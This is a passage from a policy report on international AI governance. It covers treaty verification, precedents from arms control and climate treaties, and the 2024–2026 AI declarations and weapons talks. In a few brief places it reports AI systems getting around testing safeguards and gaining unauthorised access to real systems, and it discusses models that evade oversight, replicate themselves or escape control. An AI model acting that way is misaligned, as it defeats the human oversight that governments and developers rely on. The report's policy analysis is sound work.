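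This kind of monitoring suits a limit on the size of training runs better than a ban on capabilities, but it could also help enforce process duties. If inspectors found a large training run that no developer had reported, they would know someone had skipped the required paperwork. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report by two of its researchers treats certifying model evaluations as a separate task from tracking chips and ruling out large-scale training, and a capability red line would depend on all three.

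Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They find that states can already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, within political limits, but that rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years. They already assume that developers can split training among many small data centres with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. Time is probably the larger problem, because states that want a verifiable ban in 2031 would have to start building the equipment before they agree on the ban.

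The equipment is meant to ease what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that proving its compliance makes it less secure. In one scheme, states would install simple verification devices in data centres and jointly build and inspect another data centre. Computers there could check confidential records and release only the agreed result, such as whether a training run had stayed below the limit. The same approach could in principle test whether a secret model can help with weapons.

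Someone also has to call for an inspection, and under existing arms treaties, states rarely demand one of a country that a great power protects. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, therefore proposes a global network that monitors power grids, chip exports and use of cloud computing. Unusual patterns would trigger an inspection automatically.

### Seven treaties

Many arguments about an AI treaty rely on precedents. The table gives rounded membership figures where a count has changed recently.

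| Treaty | Main obligation | Members | Major powers | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Never develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons | Almost 190 | The US, Russia and China are in; Israel is out | Annual exchanges of information; complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Never make or use chemical weapons; destroy existing ones | 193 | The US, Russia, China and India are in; Israel signed but did not ratify | Declarations, routine inspections, and inspections on demand |
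| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1996) | Regulate civilian nuclear plants and report on their safety | More than 90 | The US, Russia, China and India are in | Peer review of national reports, normally every three years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | States without nuclear weapons may not acquire them | About 190 | The US, Russia, China, France and the UK are in; India, Pakistan and Israel are out | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
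| Kyoto Protocol (2005) | Industrialised states meet emissions targets | 192 | China and India had no targets; the US never ratified; Canada left | Emissions inventories, expert review, and a penalty for missed targets |
| Paris Agreement (2016) | Every state submits and updates a climate plan | 194 | China, India, Russia and the EU are in; the US left for the second time in January 2026 | Regular reports and expert review, without penalties |
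| Mine Ban Treaty (1999) | Never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines | About 160 | The UK, France and Japan are in; the US, Russia, China and India are out | Annual reports, plus monitoring by campaigners |

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme's civilian front organisation, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious but had no right to inspect the site, and a complaint to the Security Council would have faced a Soviet veto. The West learned much more when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the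 programme in 1992.

States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention during the 1990s. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and biodefence work. Frontier developers could make both arguments about AI. The stigma against biological weapons is still strong enough that no government openly claims a right to them, but it did not stop a government that expected to keep its programme secret.

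The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit them. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. The chemical industry helped design the inspections, so AMC Insights uses the OPCW as its model for involving AI companies.

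The inspectors did less well where a state lied. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American military action, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several further chemical attacks. Russia shielded Syria, its ally, at the Security Council. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice, but none has ever done so. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the country had more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites, several times as many as Syria had declared.

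Together the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions make a good case for pairing a ban with inspection, but AI differs from both kinds of weapon. A chemist can identify a nerve agent from a sample, but nobody can determine a model's abilities by examining its weights. Sarin is gone once it has been destroyed, whereas a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Most armies had also decided that chemical and biological weapons were of limited use before they gave them up, while frontier AI is the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies. AI may be easier to police in one respect, because a large data centre is much more visible than a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine plant.

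### Nuclear safety and nuclear weapons

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the closest precedent for a minimum standard consisting of process duties. Governments write reports on their civilian nuclear plants, question each other's reports and meet to discuss them. Japan took part from the start. In 2007, a separate IAEA peer-review mission recommended that Japan clarify the role of its nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Four years later, a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima. Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the operator, the regulators and the government.

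Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety had not made Japan reform its regulator before the Fukushima accident, and members did not make the convention stricter afterwards. Switzerland proposed an amendment in 2013 that would have required states to upgrade old plants towards the standards for new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The convention has probably spread good practice, but it's hard to tell how many accidents it has prevented.

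A reactor accident does most of its damage near the plant, and the operator loses an expensive asset, so governments and operators already have strong reasons to avoid one. Operators in different countries also mostly do not race each other. An AI developer may gain a lot by moving first while people elsewhere bear much of the risk, so peer review of AI developers would have to overcome stronger incentives to take risks.

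The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty partly explains why there are so few, though American and Soviet security guarantees also reduced many allies' need for a bomb.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. States responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. It is voluntary, but most members have accepted it. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025,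 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites within two weeks. In both cases, inspectors gave other states warning, but those states still had to decide how to respond.

Nuclear inspectors can track a scarce physical material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much in time. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they also run search engines and weather forecasts, and someone can carry a finished model away on a portable drive. The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be awkward to copy. Five states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and the others received access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty that let American and Chinese companies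 keep capabilities forbidden to everyone else would create the same two classes, and AI middle powers have seen the nuclear states keep their weapons for more than 50 years despite that promise.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set a numerical emissions target for each industrialised country for 2008 to 2012. The targets averaged about 5% below 1990 emissions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30% of it, in the next period. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied, nine of them by using credits to cover excess emissions.

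The treaty achieved less than this record suggests. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew before the penalty could apply. Russia and Ukraine met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. China and India had no targets. By 2012, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50 percent higher than in 1990.

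Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target. Most of the binding duties are procedural, such as submitting a plan, reporting on it and making each new plan more ambitious than the last. Nearly every state joined, but states do not always follow even these procedures. New plans were due in February 2025, and by the end of September only about 60 of the 195 parties had submitted one, according to the UN Environment Programme. It projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if states fully carried out their plans, and 2.8°C under current policies. When states adopted the agreement in 2015, the projection was 3 to 3.5°C. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain some of this improvement, and the agreement may have helped create demand for them.

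Supporters of process duties can cite the Paris Agreement as proof that procedures attract members and that progress can follow. But every tonne of avoided emissions helps, so a climate treaty that achieves half its aim is still worth having. If the danger is one AI system that escapes control, careful behaviour by nine developers out of ten may not prevent it. Governments can also estimate emissions from fuel sales, but they have no comparable statistic for how dangerous a model is.

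### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty is the campaigners' main example of a ban that succeeded without the great powers. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013. The stigma against mines also influenced some governments outside the treaty. In 2014, the United States, which never joined, restricted its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula.

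Russia's invasion of Ukraine reversed part of this progress. Russia has used mines on a huge scale, and more than 6,000 people were killed or injured worldwide in 2024. The United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine that year. Five countries that border Russia then left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

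These states kept their promise for years and left the treaty when a neighbour that had never joined became a threat. A red line on AI without the United States or China could fail in the same way, and sooner, because advanced AI matters more to military and economic power than landmines do. The landmine treaty also made its members' territory safer even while others refused to join, because mines harm people near where they are laid. But a dangerous model built outside an AI treaty could harm people anywhere, including in member states.

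### What high compliance proves

States keep most of their treaty promises. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments usually intend to comply, and that failures often result from unclear wording, a lack of resources or the time that change takes. They recommended help and discussion, and saw little need for punishment. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Paris Agreement follow this approach.

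Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance without enforcement may show only that a treaty is shallow. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States prefer to sign treaties that require little, and they comply with those because they have to change almost nothing. As a treaty gets deeper, each state gains more by cheating, so the threat of punishment has to grow.

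Suppose ten states would each cut pollution by 0.8 units without a treaty. If a treaty requires each state to cut 1 unit, all ten comply and total cuts rise by 2 units. If it requires 10 units, only six comply, but total cuts rise by about 55 units. The stricter treaty does far more good despite its lower compliance rate.

Verification matters most for demanding treaties, because states have more to gain by cheating on them. If a state has a 30% chance of being caught and would then lose 10 units, it expects to lose 3 by cheating. That is enough to deter cheating worth 2 units, but not cheating worth 20. To deter the latter, the other states would need to raise the penalty to at least 67 units, or raise it by less and also improve inspection.

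Kyoto fits well with the argument that high compliance can reflect how little a treaty requires, since the countries with the most difficult targets either never joined or left. An AI treaty that required every frontier developer to publish a safety framework would also fit, since most large ones already do. How much change a duty requires also varies by company. A duty to admit outside evaluators would change little at Anthropic, which already has METR's researchers in its offices, but could be a major change for a developer that shares nothing. Red lines can require little change too. If no government plans to let AI launch nuclear weapons, they can all promise not to without changing their plans.

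One reply is that treaties change what states later want and are able to do. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed only to halve their use of certain chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They later agreed to eliminate these chemicals, and have now phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. All UN members belong to the protocol. But it restricts trade with non-members and pays poorer countries to comply, so it supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's view that deep agreements need strong incentives. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no such incentives, and its members declined to make it stricter after Fukushima.

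Researchers have also tried to separate a treaty's effect from states' choice to join it. Simmons found in 2000 that states which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions were more likely to avoid such restrictions. Von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the difference came from which states had signed. Simmons and Hopkins then compared similar states that had and had not signed, and still found an effect. Together, these studies suggest that treaties can influence behaviour, but less than the raw compliance figures imply.

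### Wide membership or demanding content

If deeper commitments deter states from joining, negotiators have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1998 article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, that states which want deep cooperation should start with the most committed governments and admit others as they become willing to accept the same terms. Reluctant states that join at the beginning can hold everyone to the weaker standard they prefer.

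*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments arises when a treaty sets the same policy for every member. If members can accept different levels of obligation, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others have promised. The Paris Agreement does this by letting each state set its own target, although many have chosen weak ones.

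The governments most committed to an AI treaty may be the wrong ones to start with, because they are middle powers without frontier developers. The United States and China have frontier developers, but they also have the most to lose from a demanding treaty, and each would want the strongest proof that the other was complying. They could more easily accept a shallow duty to exchange test results. This would also give their inspectors some practice, if the results were detailed enough to reveal a false report.

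## What governments have agreed to on AI so far

Governments have signed many statements about AI. When they have agreed to ban something, they have nearly always banned a particular use. They have mostly asked frontier developers to follow procedures, usually in language that nobody could enforce. None of the texts in the table forbids a developer from building a model with a dangerous capability.

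| Text | Ban, procedure or neither | States | US and China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November 2021) | Both: no social scoring or mass surveillance; impact assessments | 193 | China joined; the US was outside UNESCO at the time | Recommendation |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Neither: shared concern about frontier AI | 28 and the EU | Both | Political declaration |
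| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Procedure: governments will work out risk thresholds | 27 and the EU | US only | Political declaration |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (September 2024) | Mostly procedure: risk assessments and a duty to consider bans | More than a dozen signatories and the EU | The US signed but has not ratified; China is out | Treaty, binding on states that ratify |
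| US-China understanding on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Ban: humans must control the decision to use them | 2 | Both | Statement by two leaders |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Neither: principles for open and inclusive AI | About 60 | China only | Political declaration |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI (February 2026) | Procedure: testing, training and clear chains of command | 35 | Neither | Political declaration |
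| Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | Neither: voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI | About 90, counting organisations | Both | Political declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (July 2026) | Neither: a discussion | Open to all 193 UN members | Open to both | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Procedure: testing, incident reports, perhaps a new institution | 20 and the European Commission at launch | Neither | Leaders' appeal |
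| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | Procedure: outside testing and shared alerts | 6, with ten companies | Neither | Voluntary pledge |
| Bridgetown Call to Action (November 2026) | Neither: investment in AI for poorer countries | Issued by the summit | No reported endorsement | Appeal |

The numbers of states in different rows are not comparable. UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation together at a conference, so the 193 includes any government that had no strong view or did not object, whereas each leader who joined the Call for Control chose to sign it. The gap between 193 and 20 therefore does not show that bans are more popular than procedures.

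### Bans on uses

China endorsed UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, although its police run one of the world's largest camera networks. A recommendation carries no penalty, and a government can say that its own surveillance is targeted rather than "mass". The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The nuclear understanding is between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define that decision or provide any way to check compliance. If an AI system misread radar data and a president ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have made the decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised a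 broader concern on 24 November 2026, when he told the Security Council that linking AI to nuclear command, control and communications is "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The Council of Europe convention has the most legal force of anything in the table, but it only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and bans nothing has complied, so the provision is a process duty, even though it concerns bans. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

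### Thresholds that never arrived

Governments came closest to capability red lines in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models able to help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or able to evade human oversight, for instance by replicating without human approval. Two of the five Beijing red lines address much the same risks. The ministers undertook to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe without safeguards, but they did not ban such models. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

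The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. Its main statement was about openness, inclusion and sustainability. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

Leaders in Seoul had also launched a network of national AI safety institutes. According to the UK government, its members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". More than two years later, governments were still asking for shared incident reports in several texts, so either the network had not provided them or what it provided was not enough.

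### The Call for Control

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and then makes three requests:

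- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

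All of these are procedures. The leaders want "mandatory" testing, but they ask companies for it. Only governments can legally require testing of every company, and the signatories did not promise to legislate.

The proposed institution would give capability thresholds an international role. Crossing one would lead to a meeting but would not oblige anyone to stop. States might accept this more easily than a ban because it commits them to nothing in advance. Someone would still have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR had far more access than most inspectors would get, yet it could conclude only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one. A sensible design would let states meet when a crossing is plausible, since an unnecessary meeting would do little harm.

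Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The list at launch has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the same count. A day later, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21. Either a late signature or counting Finland twice would explain the difference.

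France is not on the launch list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made its absence the headline. On 22 September, Stanciuc also named France among the missing AI powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. Leaders can still add their names, so these counts describe only the launch.

The signatories are a varied group that includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Nearly all are AI middle powers, whose influence over frontier developers comes mainly from their markets.

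### Companies in Paris, computing power in Bridgetown

France published its own text, the Paris Call, seven weeks later. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

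The Paris Call has among the fewest participating states of any text in the table. It covers more frontier developers than the Call for Control because two of the leading American companies signed it themselves. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide when to admit a tester, while the September signatories wanted testing to be mandatory. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, said the Paris Call was too weak.

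President Macron had described a firmer position, saying that participants in the Paris talks backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026). About 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government and the leaders of major AI companies, and they could more easily support accountability in a discussion than accept a specific penalty in writing.

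Many poorer countries put access to AI first. At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's Call to Action, as described in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), also includes a request for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

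A minimum standard that only restricts foreign companies may not interest poorer countries much. The Call for Control seems to reflect this concern, since it asks for wider access to expertise and warns against widening the gap between countries. The Montreal Protocol attracted poorer countries partly by paying for their compliance. An AI agreement could attract them by offering computing power, although every new data centre would be another place to inspect.

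At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to create a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The next day, at the Security Council, he called for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and safeguards to match. He also called for binding law on autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear decisions. He was therefore asking for prohibitions on military uses and mainly for procedures on frontier AI, and governments have settled on roughly the same split.

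### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration objects to international AI rules in principle as well as to particular drafts. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. It could do both because the declaration is voluntary and commits its endorsers to very little. The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, even though the panel only assesses evidence.

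*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British think tank Chatham House, attributes the American view to self-interest. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can already regulate them at home, so an international agreement would only limit its freedom. This explanation leaves out restraint by China, a benefit the United States could get only through an agreement. An American official who expects the United States to stay ahead without an agreement will not value that benefit much.

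China presents itself as the champion of international cooperation. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, possibly based in Shanghai. Just Security sees the accompanying action plan as part of a strategy formed in opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. An organisation in Shanghai would also give China influence over the rules and a forum to complain about chip restrictions. The offer may still be sincere, but it does not show that China would support inspections.

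Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse inspections, writing that it "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. This is their assessment, not a Chinese statement, and it may be too absolute. China might be able to accept verification devices of the kind Harack and colleagues describe if they can protect a model's secrets. An offer to test these devices jointly would show how serious each government is.

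Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nearly nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with a new vision of "strategic stability" and a more pragmatic approach to AI issues. The better mood is worth something after years of hostility, but it isn't a commitment anyone could check, and this account of Chinese diplomacy comes from a Chinese university. By July, the American think tank Brookings was using a briefing called *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) to prepare participants for a dialogue, and in September Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

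The most specific thing the United States and China have agreed on about AI is still their 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which probably required neither country to change its plans.

### Britain's attempt through the G20

Britain hopes to get both into its Manchester Compact. The G20 is a sensible forum for this because its members include all six AI powers that Stanciuc listed as missing from the Call for Control.

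The G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken the compact or block it. However, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could also proceed without the United States, but the compact would then lack the country with the most frontier developers, as the Call for Control does, and would add little to that agreement.

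Britain did not sign that call at launch, but on 12 November it issued a joint statement with Norway, one of the call's sponsors, that covers AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Staying off a list that the US government dislikes may help Britain act as a broker. Britain's absence may also just mean that two groups of like-minded governments are drafting similar documents.

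### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed a ban on autonomous weapons for longer than any other AI prohibition. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. The parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2016.

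In 1995, CCW members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Blinding lasers had limited military value, and armies could keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are cheap and work when an enemy jams their radio link, and several armies want more of them.

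Most states have voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, but these resolutions asked for reports and consultations, and a government could vote yes without supporting a ban. In December 2023, 152 states voted in favor, four voted against (Russia, Belarus, India and Mali) and 11 abstained, including China. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2025, after a change of president.

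Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had reason for optimism before the CCW's review conference of November 2026. In September, more than 70 states declared themselves willing to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group had also agreed by consensus on draft elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the group's report "not the ceiling" but "the floor". Halfway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, put the number of supporters at 98, although this apparently includes states that were only open to negotiating.

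JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a UN arms conference from authorising negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had pushed for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

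The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. Both descriptions are fair. The group has to produce a full text for the first time, but a state that opposes a treaty can still refuse one in 2028. In 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

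Requiring consensus makes failure likely even when almost every state agrees. If each of 128 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that none would object would be about 28% (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). Real governments do not decide independently, and small states rarely block a proposal alone, but any proposal that one major military power seriously objects to will fail.

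China's position shows how a state can support a ban without giving up any weapon it wants. China proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* describes parallels with its own approach, which would prohibit weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and restrict the rest. But in a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal systems that nobody controls at any point, that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all of these criteria to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover any weapon with an off switch, and few generals would want a weapon without one.

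Supporters could now move the talks out of the CCW, as campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions did when progress there disappointed them. A treaty conference outside the CCW, or one that the General Assembly sets up, would not need Russian consent. It could probably produce a strong text quickly, but the treaty, like the Mine Ban Treaty, would probably have many members and none of the three largest military powers.

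The CCW talks are only a partial guide to red lines for frontier developers. Autonomous weapons are in some ways a harder case, because a ban takes a weapon away from armies that already use it, while a ban on autonomous replication would prohibit something no government has said it wants. A limit on cyber capabilities is much closer to the weapons case, since intelligence agencies want those capabilities themselves. In another way weapons are the easier case, because the CCW's members are mostly arguing about machines they can look at, yet after twelve years they still disagree about how much human control is enough.

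### The deadline at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, governments are not close to the agreement it calls for. No text from 2026 meets even the campaigners' more modest aim of a UN resolution or a joint statement to start negotiations.

The Call for Control comes closest to such a joint statement. Its signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution, but they do not list any red lines or announce treaty talks. Guterres's request for a framework within a year moves the next target to November 2027, and it concerns risk management more than prohibition. Leaders now discuss verification and capability thresholds, which few did publicly in 2024, but it is hard to say how much of this change is due to campaigners and how much to break-ins by AI systems.

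### Why the US and China sign some texts and not others

One explanation for the pattern is the content of the agreements. Two political declarations from February 2026 allow a useful comparison, because neither had legal force and neither meeting was hosted by a great power. In Delhi, about 90 states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary cooperation. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for military AI, and the United States and China did not. The declarations differ most obviously in what armies would have to do to follow them.

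Whether governments accept a text seems to depend on whether it affects something they are doing or want to do. Procedures do not necessarily attract more states than bans. The A Coruña principles were largely procedural, with commitments on testing and training, while the nuclear understanding is a ban that both countries accepted.

Whether an agreement is legally binding also affects what governments will accept, and the talks on autonomous weapons are the best evidence. The expert group had agreed on draft elements, and the conference agreed to develop them into an instrument, but opponents refused a mandate that committed them to a binding one. However, legal force cannot explain why the United States and China are missing from the Call for Control, which is not binding.

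The choice of convener also seems to matter at the margin, for instance by giving a reluctant government a convenient reason to stay away. American officials object to the UN in particular, and the US vote against a scientific panel suggests that they mean it. But in 2024 the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, though neither resolution required much.

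Great-power rivalry is the usual explanation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that substantive cooperation is difficult because AI is central to competition between states, institutions are dysfunctional, and states disagree over priorities. They would therefore strengthen the existing loose set of institutions instead of building a new one. Rivalry explains well why neither side wants inspectors from the other. It explains less well why the United States was on the same side as Russia on autonomous weapons, and it did not prevent the agreement in Lima.

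American elections explain some of the remaining differences in what governments have agreed to. Under Biden, the United States signed the Seoul statement and the Council of Europe convention, and voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement, which was weaker than Seoul's, and reversed its vote on autonomous weapons. AI was central to competition with China under both presidents, so that rivalry alone cannot explain the change. An international minimum standard would need to be designed to survive a change of administration.

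The cases fit the argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states prefer agreements which require little of them. The United States and China have both signed when a text would not change their behaviour, whether it was a ban, as in Lima, or a set of general principles, as in Delhi. This judgement rests on a dozen overlapping cases, in which content, legal force and timing often changed together. Still, it suggests that replacing red lines with process duties won't be enough to get both countries to join. A duty to let foreign inspectors examine unreleased models would probably meet more resistance than a ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons.

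### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues think better drafting will not solve this. They describe the United States and China as deadlocked, the middle powers as worried about losing access to technology, and international institutions as lacking expertise and power. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great for governments and companies to ignore. The trigger could be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, or an AI system that escapes control.

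A crisis would help because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes coordination look like the solution. Their main precedents are the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Basel III rules for banks. They also discuss the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, after which governments strengthened their cyber authorities, and the disjointed response to COVID-19, which they treat as a warning. Although they do not want a crisis, they want governments to prepare for one by drafting treaty frameworks that already include red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up back-channels between rival governments.

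Crises often do not lead to stricter international rules. The Fukushima accident, for example, did not produce a stricter Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Option Space, a newsletter that compared past disasters, concludes that successful cooperation seems to depend on five conditions being in place before the crisis, and that without them even severe incidents can produce poor responses. Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree, finding that responses work best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. If so, the crisis only partly explains a successful response, and some of the credit belongs to the people who built those institutions beforehand.

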